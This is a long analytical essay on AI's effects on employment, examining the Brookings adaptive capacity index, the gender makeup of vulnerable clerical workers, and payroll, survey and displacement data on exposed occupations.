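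University towns stand out on both the Tufts map and Manning and Aguirre's. GlobeSt's *University Cities Emerge as Hidden Hotspots for AI-Driven Displacement* (2026), an article on a real estate news site, reported the Tufts result two months after Brookings had drawn attention to college towns. Tufts's Digital Planet names Durham, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor, where many people work in research and technology. Manning and Aguirre's examples are instead Laramie, Huntsville and Stillwater, where clerical and administrative staff make up an unusually large share of the workforce. A university employs both kinds of workers, so a town could easily rank high on both maps, but each ranking would reflect a different group of workers.

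## Why most of the vulnerable workers are women

About 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are women, a share Manning and colleagues calculated from Lightcast's employment data. The share is high because women hold most of the jobs in the ten occupations that make up the group. Gender is not one of the four measures in the index, so a man and a woman who both work as secretaries get the same score.

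General office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up 82% of the group. More than four in five workers in these three occupations must be women for women to make up 86% of the group, even if every worker in the other seven is a woman. Mark Muro of Brookings told CBS News that the result is more about "what women do in the economy rather than what they are".

Gender can still affect the scores indirectly. If secretaries have saved little because employers pay less for work that women usually do, their low savings affect their score.

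Women make up 86% of the vulnerable workers, or about 5.2 million women compared with 0.9 million men. Women are 47.1% of employed people in the US, according to official figures quoted in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of people at work. If their share is the same among the roughly 145 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's sample, about 68 million of those workers are women. The vulnerable group then includes 7.7% of employed women and 1.1% of employed men, or about one woman in 13 and one man in 90.

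A woman is about seven times as likely as a man to be in the vulnerable group, but more than 92% of employed women are outside it. Most highly exposed women are probably outside it too. If women held half of the 37.1 million highly exposed jobs, 28% of those women would be in vulnerable occupations, compared with 5% of the men. The Brookings summary doesn't give women's share of all highly exposed workers, or of the 26.5 million with above-median adaptability.

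The finding that most vulnerable workers are women depends less on the exact cutoffs than the count of 6.1 million does. General office clerks are close to both cutoffs, and without them the count would fall to 3.6 million. But even if all 2.5 million clerks were women, women would still make up about 76% of the remaining vulnerable workers.

### Is women's work more exposed to AI?

Studies disagree about whether women's jobs are more exposed than men's overall. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that the share of women's jobs exposed to generative AI is almost double the share of men's. Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025), in *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, found that a larger share of women than men work in exposed occupations in most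 of the six economies they studied. They concluded that women are both more likely to benefit from AI and more vulnerable to disruption.

But the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, puts men's and women's overall exposure at about the same level. In Germany, *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market* (Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings, 2026) used job postings on Indeed to estimate how much AI could change each occupation, and found no clear relationship with the occupation's share of women.

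The studies may disagree partly because they define AI differently. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that exposure to LLMs is higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI more broadly is higher in male-dominated ones. Manning and Aguirre's exposure scores cover only LLMs, so women's work probably scores higher than it would on a broader measure.

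Averages for female-dominated occupations also hide large differences, because they combine jobs such as care work and office clerking. Sondergeld and colleagues found very little potential for AI to change care work, which mostly women do, or construction, which mostly men do. The OECD finds men and women about equally exposed overall, but it also reports that clerical occupations are highly exposed and disproportionately employ women, especially women without degrees.

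Cerquitelli also finds that exposure in male-dominated occupations is concentrated in skilled, well-paid work, while in female-dominated occupations it is fairly even across the range of skill and pay. This suggests that the correlation of 0.50 between exposure and adaptive capacity may come mostly from the jobs men do. A man in a highly exposed occupation is likely to be well paid and to have savings, but a woman in one could be a lawyer or a receptionist. Manning and Aguirre could test this by calculating the correlation separately for male- and female-dominated occupations.

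### Pew's comparison of men and women in the same occupations

Exposure studies can't show how women's employment in exposed jobs is changing. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an October 2026 study from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, compares average employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

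Pew used O\*NET to score 480 occupations by how much generative AI could perform or assist with their important tasks. The scores run from 0 for the least exposed occupation to 3.5. According to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a local news report on the analysis, carpenters score 0.80, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10. Pew compared men's and women's employment growth within each occupation, then examined whether the gap was wider in more exposed occupations.

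Each one-point increase in exposure was associated with 6.3% growth in men's employment and 0.2% growth in women's. These figures describe how growth differed between occupations one point apart on the scale, not the total change in employment between the two periods.

Pew also published the model's estimates for both ends of the scale. The increases compound from one point to the next, as the men's figures show:

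0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178

The 0.951 is the 4.9% decline in men's employment at a score of 0, and the 1.178 is the 17.8% growth at a score of 3.5. The same method gives approximate values for the scores in between, which Pew's table doesn't include:

| Exposure score | Occupation with that score | Men's employment | Women's employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Least exposed | −4.9% | −0.1% |
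| 0.80 | Carpenters | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.64 | Bank tellers | +5.1% | +0.2% |
| 3.10 | Software developers | +14.9% | +0.4% |
| 3.5 | Top of the scale | +17.8% | +0.5% |

These values come from Pew's fitted lines, so actual employment of carpenters or bank tellers may have changed quite differently. The lines for men and women cross at a score of about 0.8, below which women's employment did better than men's. At the top of the scale, employment of both sexes combined grew by 9.3%, so the analysis doesn't show that highly exposed occupations were shrinking.

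The gap is concentrated among people without four-year degrees. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the estimates for each level of education:

| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
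| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

Neither estimate for people with bachelor's degrees is statistically significant. For women with a high school diploma or less, the estimate implies that if two occupations started with equal employment, the one two points higher on the scale would end up with about 18% less (0.905 squared is 0.82).

The percentages for men may reflect small numbers of people. Pew notes that a relatively small share of men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, since many drive trucks, build houses or move freight. If an office occupation employed 10,000 men and 200,000 women with no education beyond high school, 8.8% growth among the men would add 880 workers, while a 9.5% decline among the women would remove 19,000.

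Pew compared women with men in the same occupations, which Adkins's headline misses by calling "women's jobs" more vulnerable. Pew's finding is therefore separate from the 86%, which comes entirely from the different jobs that men and women hold.

### How much of the gap could be due to AI?

Comparing men and women within the same occupation rules out some explanations. If high interest rates reduced hiring of bank tellers, for instance, they would probably affect male and female tellers about equally. But Pew says that other developments also affected employment between the two periods, and that its results don't show that AI caused the gap.

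Given the years Pew chose, its estimates could also reflect causes other than generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a lasting change that happened in 2021 would count in the estimates even though hardly anyone was using generative AI at work then. Leaving out 2020–22 removes the temporary disruption of the pandemic but not its lasting effects. Older trends could also contribute. Emily Rolen, an economist who leads BLS's employment projections, told Fortune (2026) that technology such as word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling tools had limited demand for office and administrative workers over the last several rounds of projections. Pew could check for such trends by repeating the analysis for 2014–16 and 2017–19. A similar gap in those years would suggest a cause other than generative AI.

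Rising education could explain some of the decline among women without degrees. The estimates for women are large and negative in two of the three education groups and barely positive in the third, yet the estimate for all women is slightly positive. This can happen if the number of women with degrees is growing and many of them work in exposed occupations. Suppose an office employs 60 women without degrees and 40 women with degrees. Ten of the women without degrees retire, and ten female graduates replace them. Employment of women without degrees falls by 17%, even though nobody lost her job and the office still employs 100 women.

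Education alone can't easily explain why men without degrees gained jobs in the same occupations. It could only do so if employers were replacing less-educated women with graduates while hiring more less-educated men, or if these women and men did different work under the same job title. Pew compared employment totals and didn't follow individual workers, so its data can't be used to distinguish layoffs from retirements, moves to better jobs or reduced hiring.

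Payroll data point to a different pattern for young workers. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the payroll company ADP track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, and Lichtenberg reports their first results by gender. Among people aged 22 to 25, women's employment grew more slowly than men's even in jobs that AI barely affects:

| Exposure group | Women, annual change since late 2022 | Men, annual change since late 2022 | Gap |
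| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |

The researchers judged these gaps "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure". They attribute gender differences in how employment varies with exposure mainly to men and women working in different occupations. In their sample, 43.8% of women are in the most exposed category, compared with 32.4% of men.

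Both analyses could be right. The Stanford and ADP figures by gender cover people in their early twenties and combine all levels of education, while Pew found its gap among people of all ages without degrees. A gap mainly among older women without degrees would show up in Pew's data and hardly at all in the payroll data. Such a gap would matter for Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group, because secretaries are more likely than other workers to be 55 or older. But neither analysis reports results by gender, age and education together, so the evidence that AI is hurting women in clerical jobs more than men in the same jobs is still weak.

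### Disadvantages the index doesn't measure

Men and women can also have different chances of adapting within the same occupation. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, review research on several reasons for this:

- Women do more unpaid care work, which leaves them less time to retrain or learn to use AI.
- Employers may judge women more harshly for using AI. When UK evaluators saw identical résumés written with AI's help, they were twice as likely to question the woman's competence as the man's.
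- Women hold more of the part-time, temporary and low-paid jobs that employers are more likely to cut.
- Employers may see work as easier to replace if they already regard it as mere support for someone else's job.

Seo and Chung base their framework on existing studies and don't estimate how much each factor affects employment. They also sometimes treat exposure as replacement. They write that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be *replaced*, but according to Lichtenberg, the ILO found that women's jobs are nearly twice as likely to be *exposed*.

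Their point that women use generative AI less may also be out of date. In *The Gender Gap in AI*, another Pew analysis, Park (2026) found that similar shares of American men and women now use chatbots, although men use them more often.

The most obvious omission from the index is time to retrain. A displaced payroll clerk who looks after her children or parents every evening may be unable to take a course, even if her skills carry over well to another occupation. She gets the same score as a colleague with free evenings. If Seo and Chung are right about care work, women's adaptive capacity is on average lower than the index implies, in well-paid occupations as well as clerical ones.

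But care work and harsher judgments of women who use AI would presumably affect graduates too, and Pew found almost no gap among graduates. Insecure contracts fit Pew's pattern better if they are more common among women without degrees.

Family finances could make these women more or less able to adapt than the index indicates. The index leaves out partners' earnings, so a secretary whose spouse has a good salary could score the same as one who supports two children alone. Chetty's evidence on savings is also less informative about this group, because both of his samples consisted of men.

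### Secretaries and telephone operators

Allison Elias, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that secretaries and other administrative staff often hoped new technologies would free them for higher-level work and help their careers. Instead, their employers often expected them to do more work for the same pay or less, and they continued to report low job satisfaction. Elias wrote *The Rise of Corporate Feminism* (2022), a history of women in American offices from 1960 to 1990.

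According to UVA Darden's (2023) summary of the book, Elias also argues that feminist messages about individual merit and equality unintentionally lowered the status of secretarial work, even as women advanced elsewhere in the workplace.

This history shows a harm that the study doesn't cover, since adaptive capacity is about what happens after people lose their jobs. A secretary who keeps her job may still have twice as many managers to support and no raise. Elias expects clerical workers to have little say over how their employers use AI and thinks "their exit opportunities are going to be pretty low", which would also leave them with less power to bargain.

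Telephone operators are a better comparison for actual displacement. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early 20th century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network, which eliminated most operators' jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses differences in when cities switched over to estimate the effects, and links census records to follow individual operators.

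A decade later, the women who had already been working as operators were more likely than their peers to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. But automation didn't reduce the overall employment of the young women who came after them. Growth in clerical and service jobs, some of them in new kinds of work, made up for the lost operator jobs.

*Adjusting to Automation*, a blog post on the research, points out that many women of that period left the workforce as they married and had children, so part of the effect on operators needs careful interpretation. An operator who was about to leave anyway lost less when her job disappeared. But operating was also one of the few jobs in which a woman could have a career, so automation could hurt those who wanted to stay.

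Two differences between today's clerical workers and the operators make the comparison less reassuring. First, the operators were mostly young, so those who wanted to keep working had decades to recover, while secretaries are older than the workforce as a whole. Second, clerical work absorbed many of the young women who might once have become operators, but it is now exposed to AI. Six of the ten vulnerable occupations are clerical, so a displaced payroll clerk may be looking for office jobs that AI is changing at the same time. Manning and colleagues warn that their index is less informative in that situation, because it relies mainly on evidence from localized job losses that left related occupations stable.

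As with the operators, young women's employment could look healthy in ten years even if many of the 5.2 million women now in vulnerable occupations fare badly.

### Could AI raise pay or demand in clerical jobs?

Some evidence suggests that technology can benefit office workers. Eliza Forsythe, an economist at the University of Illinois, and a colleague studied what happened as employers introduced more software into secretarial and other office support jobs. According to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries*, the jobs came to require more skill, and wages for college-educated women in them rose more than 3% on average. Wages and employment in the surrounding area also rose modestly.

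But the software also reduced total employment in office support. University of Illinois' *Economy benefits when secretarial jobs require more computer skills* describes the benefits for office support workers as mixed. The software helped the local economy and the graduates who kept or got these jobs. These results fit the possibility that graduates account for some of the decline Pew found among women without degrees.

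Other evidence is more encouraging but less specific to clerical work. The OECD found that between 2012 and 2022, employment grew faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that women's employment in those occupations grew faster than men's. It attributes the difference to women entering fields traditionally dominated by men. That trend helps women who become engineers or managers, but it is weak evidence about the prospects of a secretary in her fifties. The period also ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so the finding doesn't cover its effects on employment.

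Hampole and colleagues' research on concentrated exposure suggests that the effect could also depend on how much of a job AI takes over. A medical secretary could benefit if AI handled transcription and she spent the time saved helping patients arrange their care. She would be worse off if the clinic instead assigned more doctors to each secretary.

Researchers have rarely studied which of these outcomes is more common in clerical work. Beth Livingston, a management professor at the University of Iowa, searched hundreds of publications from recent decades for studies of how technology affects office and clerical workers. She found few, according to Tippie College of Business' *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* (2026).

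## How far the score predicts what happens after job loss

Nobody appears to have tested the adaptive capacity index on workers who lost their jobs to AI. Manning and Aguirre built it from studies of earlier layoffs, and they don't check whether people from high-scoring occupations recovered better than those from low-scoring ones. A proper test would follow both groups for several years, and many of the layoffs employers blame on AI are too recent for that.

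Official figures allow a rough check, although they cover layoffs for any reason. Professional and managerial work scores far higher on the index than administrative support, so one would expect a higher reemployment rate among people displaced from professional and managerial jobs. According to *Worker Displacement* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 65.3% of long-tenured workers displaced from management and professional jobs between 2023 and 2025 had work in January 2026, compared with 69.2% of those from sales and office jobs. BLS describes the rates for the major occupational groups as little different from one another. BLS figures from the previous survey, which separate office support from sales, show a reemployment rate of 68.4% for office support, against 65.7% for all displaced workers.

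The index could still predict how much a layoff hurts, because reemployment alone doesn't show that. A secretary who now works in a shop for less money counts as reemployed, while an analyst with a year's savings may be unemployed because she is still turning down offers. Pay cuts have become more common among displaced workers in general. Of those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier.

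The age measure fits the new figures better. Among displaced workers aged 25 to 54, 72.9% had found work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. That gap of about 16 points is almost the same as the one Farber found after the 2007–2009 recession, though his younger group covered a narrower age range.

Another rough check comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, an NBER conference paper by Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026). They used the government's monthly household survey to estimate how often unemployed people find work. Between 2012 and May 2026, about 24% of those from occupations with exposure of at least 50% found a job in an average month, compared with 27% to 28% of those from less exposed occupations. If those rates were constant, searches would last roughly 4.2 months on average for the more exposed group and 3.6 months for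 the less exposed group.

Ahn and Carollo think skilled jobs probably take longer to find. Their figures aren't a clean test either, because they include people who quit or had never worked. But the figures don't support the Brookings summary's expectation that highly exposed workers would find new jobs quickly. Exposed workers' clear advantage in these data is that they rarely become unemployed, which the index doesn't measure.

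Figures on people displaced by AI itself are scarce. According to Food Logistics' *AI-Driven Disruption Accelerating Job Loss*, LHH, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, found that 36.9% of its clients who lost jobs because of AI were working again within three months, compared with 46.2% of its other clients. LHH sells career services, and its clients aren't a random sample of displaced workers. The comparison also doesn't separate occupations, so it can't show whether clerks did worse than programmers.

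### People with the same job title

Computer network architects score 99 as a group. If the two architects in the Brookings summary were scored individually, the 30-year-old in San Francisco would score higher than the 56-year-old on age and location, and probably on transferable skills, though the older one might have more savings. Manning and colleagues give similar examples of software developers with very different savings and office clerks in very different job markets.

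These differences could change the study's totals a great deal. If one in five of the 26.5 million highly exposed workers in above-median occupations ranked individually in the bottom quarter, the study would fail to count 5.3 million people as vulnerable, almost as many as the 6.1 million in vulnerable occupations. And some of those 6.1 million have savings and good job prospects.

Manning and Aguirre accept this criticism. They write that data on individuals could identify vulnerable people more precisely, and they leave that to future research. Part of this work looks possible already, because the survey they use for savings also records each respondent's age and occupation. Researchers could use it to estimate how many workers across all highly exposed occupations are both over 55 and short of savings, though it has too few respondents in some occupations to give reliable results for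 each one.

Ahn and Carollo estimate each person's chance of finding a job if unemployed, which they call *hirability*, and describe this as extending Manning and Aguirre's idea to individual workers. Differences in hirability between people widened from the end of 2022, and AI exposure and employers' adoption of AI account for most of the increase. But Ahn and Carollo use these estimates to study the labor market as a whole, and don't test whether the index's four measures predict who finds work.

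### When similar jobs shrink together

If AI lets most employers manage with fewer payroll clerks and bookkeepers, a payroll clerk would still score the same for transferable skills, even though the jobs those skills lead to, such as bookkeeping, would also be disappearing.

Manning and colleagues therefore warn that the index is less informative when related occupations shrink at the same time. In that case, they say, the number of jobs available may matter more than any characteristic of the individual worker.

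The transferability formula makes this problem worse, because it doesn't lower the weight of destination occupations for being exposed to AI. It gives less weight to occupations that BLS expects to grow slowly, and Anthropic found that BLS tends to project slower growth for occupations with higher observed exposure. But that relationship is far too weak to matter here. An occupation with 60% observed exposure would typically get a weight only about 3.5% lower than an equally large occupation with none.

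One possible discount would be to multiply each destination's weight by one minus its exposure. The clerical occupation in the earlier invented example got a transferability score of 0.81, mostly because its skills closely matched those of a large office occupation. Suppose that this office occupation has an exposure of 55% and that the other destination, warehouse work, has an exposure of 10%. The weights would change from 2.2 and 0.9 to

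2.2 × 0.45 = 0.99 and 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81

and the score would fall to (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.38) ÷ 1.80 = 0.72.

This discount is probably too large, since exposure often changes a job without eliminating it. Even a smaller discount would tend to lower the scores of office and professional occupations, whose closest matches are also exposed, relative to manual occupations. That would weaken the study's main correlation, between exposure and adaptive capacity. If the discount eliminated the modest correlation between exposure and transferability and left the others unchanged, the main correlation would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40.

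Manning and Aguirre reply that economy-wide effects could either widen or narrow the differences they found. Their evidence is mostly *partial equilibrium*, meaning it describes what happens to some workers while the rest of the economy stays roughly the same. That assumption would fail if displaced clerks crowded into child care or if AI made whole sets of skills redundant. Manning and Aguirre think past relationships are most likely to stop holding if many industries adopt AI quickly.

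Some of the study's evidence comes from broad downturns, however. Farber's age gap dates from a severe recession, and the study cites Caratelli (2024), who found that wealthier workers' earnings fall less in recessions. The real earnings of workers with below-median wealth fell by 10% after the 2007–2009 recession. Savings and age may therefore still help predict who copes when millions lose their jobs at once. The evidence for dense job markets is weaker here because much of it comes from closures of individual plants and firms. Even a severe recession is an imperfect guide to AI displacement, since most occupations start hiring again when the recession ends.

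A 2026 review of AI and jobs published by Brookings contrasts AI with competition from Chinese imports, which did the most damage in certain local job markets. Clerical jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country, so people who lose them may still find plenty of other work nearby. That would help clerks who are willing to change occupations more than those who want another clerical job.

### Losing out in a growing occupation

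Papanikolaou warned that workers can do badly even when their occupation does well. His evidence comes from *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), which he wrote with Leonid Kogan, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, then examined how new technologies affected individual US workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010.

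The researchers distinguished between two kinds of technology. They treated technologies related to routine tasks as mainly *labor-saving*, because people can write such tasks down as explicit instructions for a machine. They treated technologies related to non-routine tasks as mainly *labor-augmenting*, because machines of that period couldn't fully perform those tasks. Papanikolaou summarizes the results:

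| | Labor-saving technology | Labor-augmenting technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pay in the occupation | Fell, through fewer jobs and lower average wages | Rose, mostly through more jobs |
| Earnings of workers already in it | Fell | Fell by less |
| Which of those workers lost most | No systematic link to age or to pay relative to peers | Older workers and those paid more than their peers |

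Labor-saving technology hurt workers in manufacturing and services, in manual and cognitive jobs, and with and without college degrees. More than half of the average loss came from workers who changed employers, often involuntarily, and took a large cut in earnings.

Papanikolaou infers that relatively well-paid workers are often paid for skills that are valuable only in their own occupation. Those skills lose value when the technology changes.

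This matters for professionals with high scores, such as financial and investment analysts, who score 99. If AI lets each analyst cover more companies, banks might hire more analysts who are good at using it. A 50-year-old who earns well because she has mastered the older methods could lose her job even while banks are hiring, and other banks might not pay for her experience. Her savings would pay the bills for a while, but her occupation's score of 99 would be a poor guide to her chances of earning as much again.

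The study compares workers with peers in the same occupation and industry, so it doesn't show that people in well-paid occupations lose more. Its estimates cover everyone who was already in the occupation, so they combine the risk of losing a job with the losses that follow, and don't isolate recovery after a layoff. The estimates give reason to doubt that a high score protects senior professionals, but they don't justify ranking analysts below secretaries.

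It is also unclear which column of the table will apply to AI. LLMs can do some of the non-routine work that machines couldn't do before 2010. If AI is labor-saving for analysts, the earlier pattern suggests that both young and old analysts would lose, and the index's age measure would poorly predict who is hurt. The same applies to clerical workers, whose tasks are more routine.

Manning and Aguirre cite only the finding from this research that supports their age measure. Labor-augmenting technologies had almost no effect on younger workers' earnings and a significant negative effect on older workers', a difference of 1.7 percentage points. They don't mention that age made no systematic difference for labor-saving technologies. More broadly, they defend their approach by saying they don't try to predict who will lose a job. That answers the objection about occupations that grow, but it leaves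 open whether the four measures correctly describe the costs of job loss for a worker whose expertise has lost its value.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

So far, the clearest change in exposed occupations is a fall in the number of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study updated in August, uses ADP payroll records through June 2026. The records cover 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout. The researchers divide occupations into five groups using GPT-4's 2023 exposure labels.

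Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

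The declines among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, rather than using it to assist them. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and list several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In regressions comparing the most and least exposed fifths, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, but accounting for education halves the gap to 9 points. Education could be a separate cause, or it could be part of how AI affects work, since LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
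- The gap also moved before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline only undid the pandemic boom.
- National data show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

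In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, a finding relevant to clerical work. The researchers suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

### Why other data show less

In *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 analysis for the Washington-based Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found almost no sign of AI's effects on workers in the national household survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers weren't leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. Unemployment rose among young workers and recent graduates whether or not their occupations were exposed.

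Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five exposure measures and got broadly similar results. But under the two measures that used LLMs to rate tasks, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among exposed workers. One of these measures was GPT-4's version of the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. An unemployed person's exposure depends on their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no exposure score. If law firms stopped hiring paralegals, payroll records would show fewer young paralegals, but the unemployment rate for paralegals might not change. The household survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so its results for young workers in particular occupations are unreliable.

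Newer results from the household survey look less reassuring. Ahn and Carollo found that between late 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among workers with exposure of at least 75%. It rose by 0.6 points among those with exposure between 50% and 75%, and by 0.4 points in the two less exposed groups. The top group, which includes programmers and data entry keyers, contains only 4% of the labor force, so an average for the most exposed fifth could easily hide a rise in its unemployment. Ahn and Carollo also used a different exposure measure from Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main one and had more than a year of additional data.

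The Economic Innovation Group also published a 2026 paper by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet that offers a different explanation. According to the Brookings review, the paper found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and better fits the rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and found that their estimate for young workers barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

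A third group of researchers, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), compared more and less exposed occupations in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or in the rate at which people lost or left jobs. The estimates pointed toward harm but were small enough to rule out large-scale displacement. American workers expect much worse. In the researchers' survey, they put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average.

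### Fewer hires or more layoffs?

Both the payroll and household data show that employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. The employment gap between the two groups opened because employers hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations.

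Ahn and Carollo find the same for workers of all ages. They focus on workers in highly exposed occupations, in industries where many job postings list AI skills. Unemployment in this group rose by slightly less than 1 percentage point between late 2022 and May 2026. The group's job-finding rate fell more than other groups' did, while its job-loss rate changed by about the same amount.

A simple formula shows how unemployment can rise without extra layoffs. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

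s ÷ (s + f)

Since 2012, this group's layoff rate has averaged 0.7% and its job-finding rate 22.9%, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.0%. If the job-finding rate dropped to 18% and the layoff rate stayed the same, unemployment would settle at 3.7%.

Workers in this group also moved between employers less often. From about 2025, workers in the most exposed occupations increasingly reported that their duties had changed within the same job. Ahn and Carollo conclude that employers are reorganizing work internally while hiring less. They also found that hiring recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026, so the decline may not last.

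Employers' announcements give a different impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) found that companies cited AI for 116,175 planned job cuts from January to August, about 22% of the total. AI was the most-cited reason every month from March to July, then ranked fourth in August, with 3,462 cuts. These are companies' own explanations, and the Brookings review points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a layoff than admit to hiring too many people. The eight-month total is also small compared with the 7.4 million workers displaced for all reasons between 2023 and 2025.

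### What the index misses when hiring slows

The index measures how much losing a job would hurt a worker, so it doesn't cover people who never get the job. A 23-year-old who trained as a paralegal, found no opening and now works in a café would appear in Manning and Aguirre's data as a food service worker with low exposure to AI. She would not be among the 37.1 million highly exposed workers or the 6.1 million of them classed as vulnerable.

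Her loss may be modest if other good jobs are growing, as they were for the young women who came after the telephone operators. In the payroll data, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022. Falling employment in those occupations reduced total employment in that age group by about 6%, and growth in less exposed jobs offset about two thirds of that drop. But the data don't show whether those jobs pay as well or lead to comparable careers.

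A hiring slowdown could distort the index. If employers stop hiring young paralegals, the share of paralegals over 55 rises and the occupation's adaptive capacity score falls, although no paralegal has become less adaptable.

Slower hiring also affects people the index does cover. Displaced workers whose savings, skills and score haven't changed since 2022 will still take longer to find a job if employers in their field are filling fewer vacancies. Job-finding rates have fallen most for highly exposed workers, so the study may overstate how well they would do today compared with everyone else.

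### What has happened to clerical jobs

Employment figures for the study's largest vulnerable occupations are mixed. According to BLS data reported by the Daily Herald, the number of secretaries, excluding medical, legal and executive secretaries, fell by 31,030, or 1.8%, in the year to May 2025. The number of customer service representatives, who aren't in the vulnerable group, fell by 130,180, or 4.8%.

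By contrast, the number of medical secretaries, who are in the vulnerable group, is growing fast, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Even with them included, total employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% over the same year, while employment across the economy rose by 0.8%. Medical secretaries are slightly more exposed than ordinary secretaries, so exposure can't explain why one occupation grew and the other shrank. Demand for health care is a likelier reason.

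Like Pew's figures, employment totals don't distinguish layoffs from retirements. If 3% of secretaries retired in a year, employers could have cut the total by 1.8% without laying anyone off, by replacing only two of every five who retired.

Clerical workers may also have felt only part of AI's effect so far. Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores suggest. If employers adopt AI to the extent those scores suggest, the employment figures to May 2025 will be a poor guide to future employment.

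### Would retraining be enough?

Papanikolaou and five coauthors have since modeled how workers might adapt over the next two decades. They presented the paper, *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), at an NBER conference in July. In their model, each worker has some skills that AI can learn and some that it can't. Employers collect data as people work. With enough data, an employer can automate part of a job and keep the worker, or automate all of it and fire the worker. Unemployed people can pay to retrain to gain more of the skills that AI can't learn.

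The results depend on how well AI and human skills work together. When an employer automates part of a job, output before costs is

(hᵖ + dᵖ)^(1/p)

where h is the worker's non-automatable skill, d is the data that AI uses, and p measures how easily one can replace the other. At p = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so one unit of each produces 2 units of output. The researchers estimate p at 0.484, which raises output to about 4.2. A worker with skills that AI lacks is therefore still worth employing even when AI is very good at the rest of the job.

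The researchers then changed several conditions, mostly over the period to 2042, and calculated where unemployment would settle:

| Change | Long-run unemployment | Retraining rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| Cost of adopting AI falls 90% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Exposure rises ninefold | 6.3% | 68.7% |
| Both of the above | 5.0% | 56.5% |
| Data become obsolete 90% more slowly | 6.2% | 34.1% |
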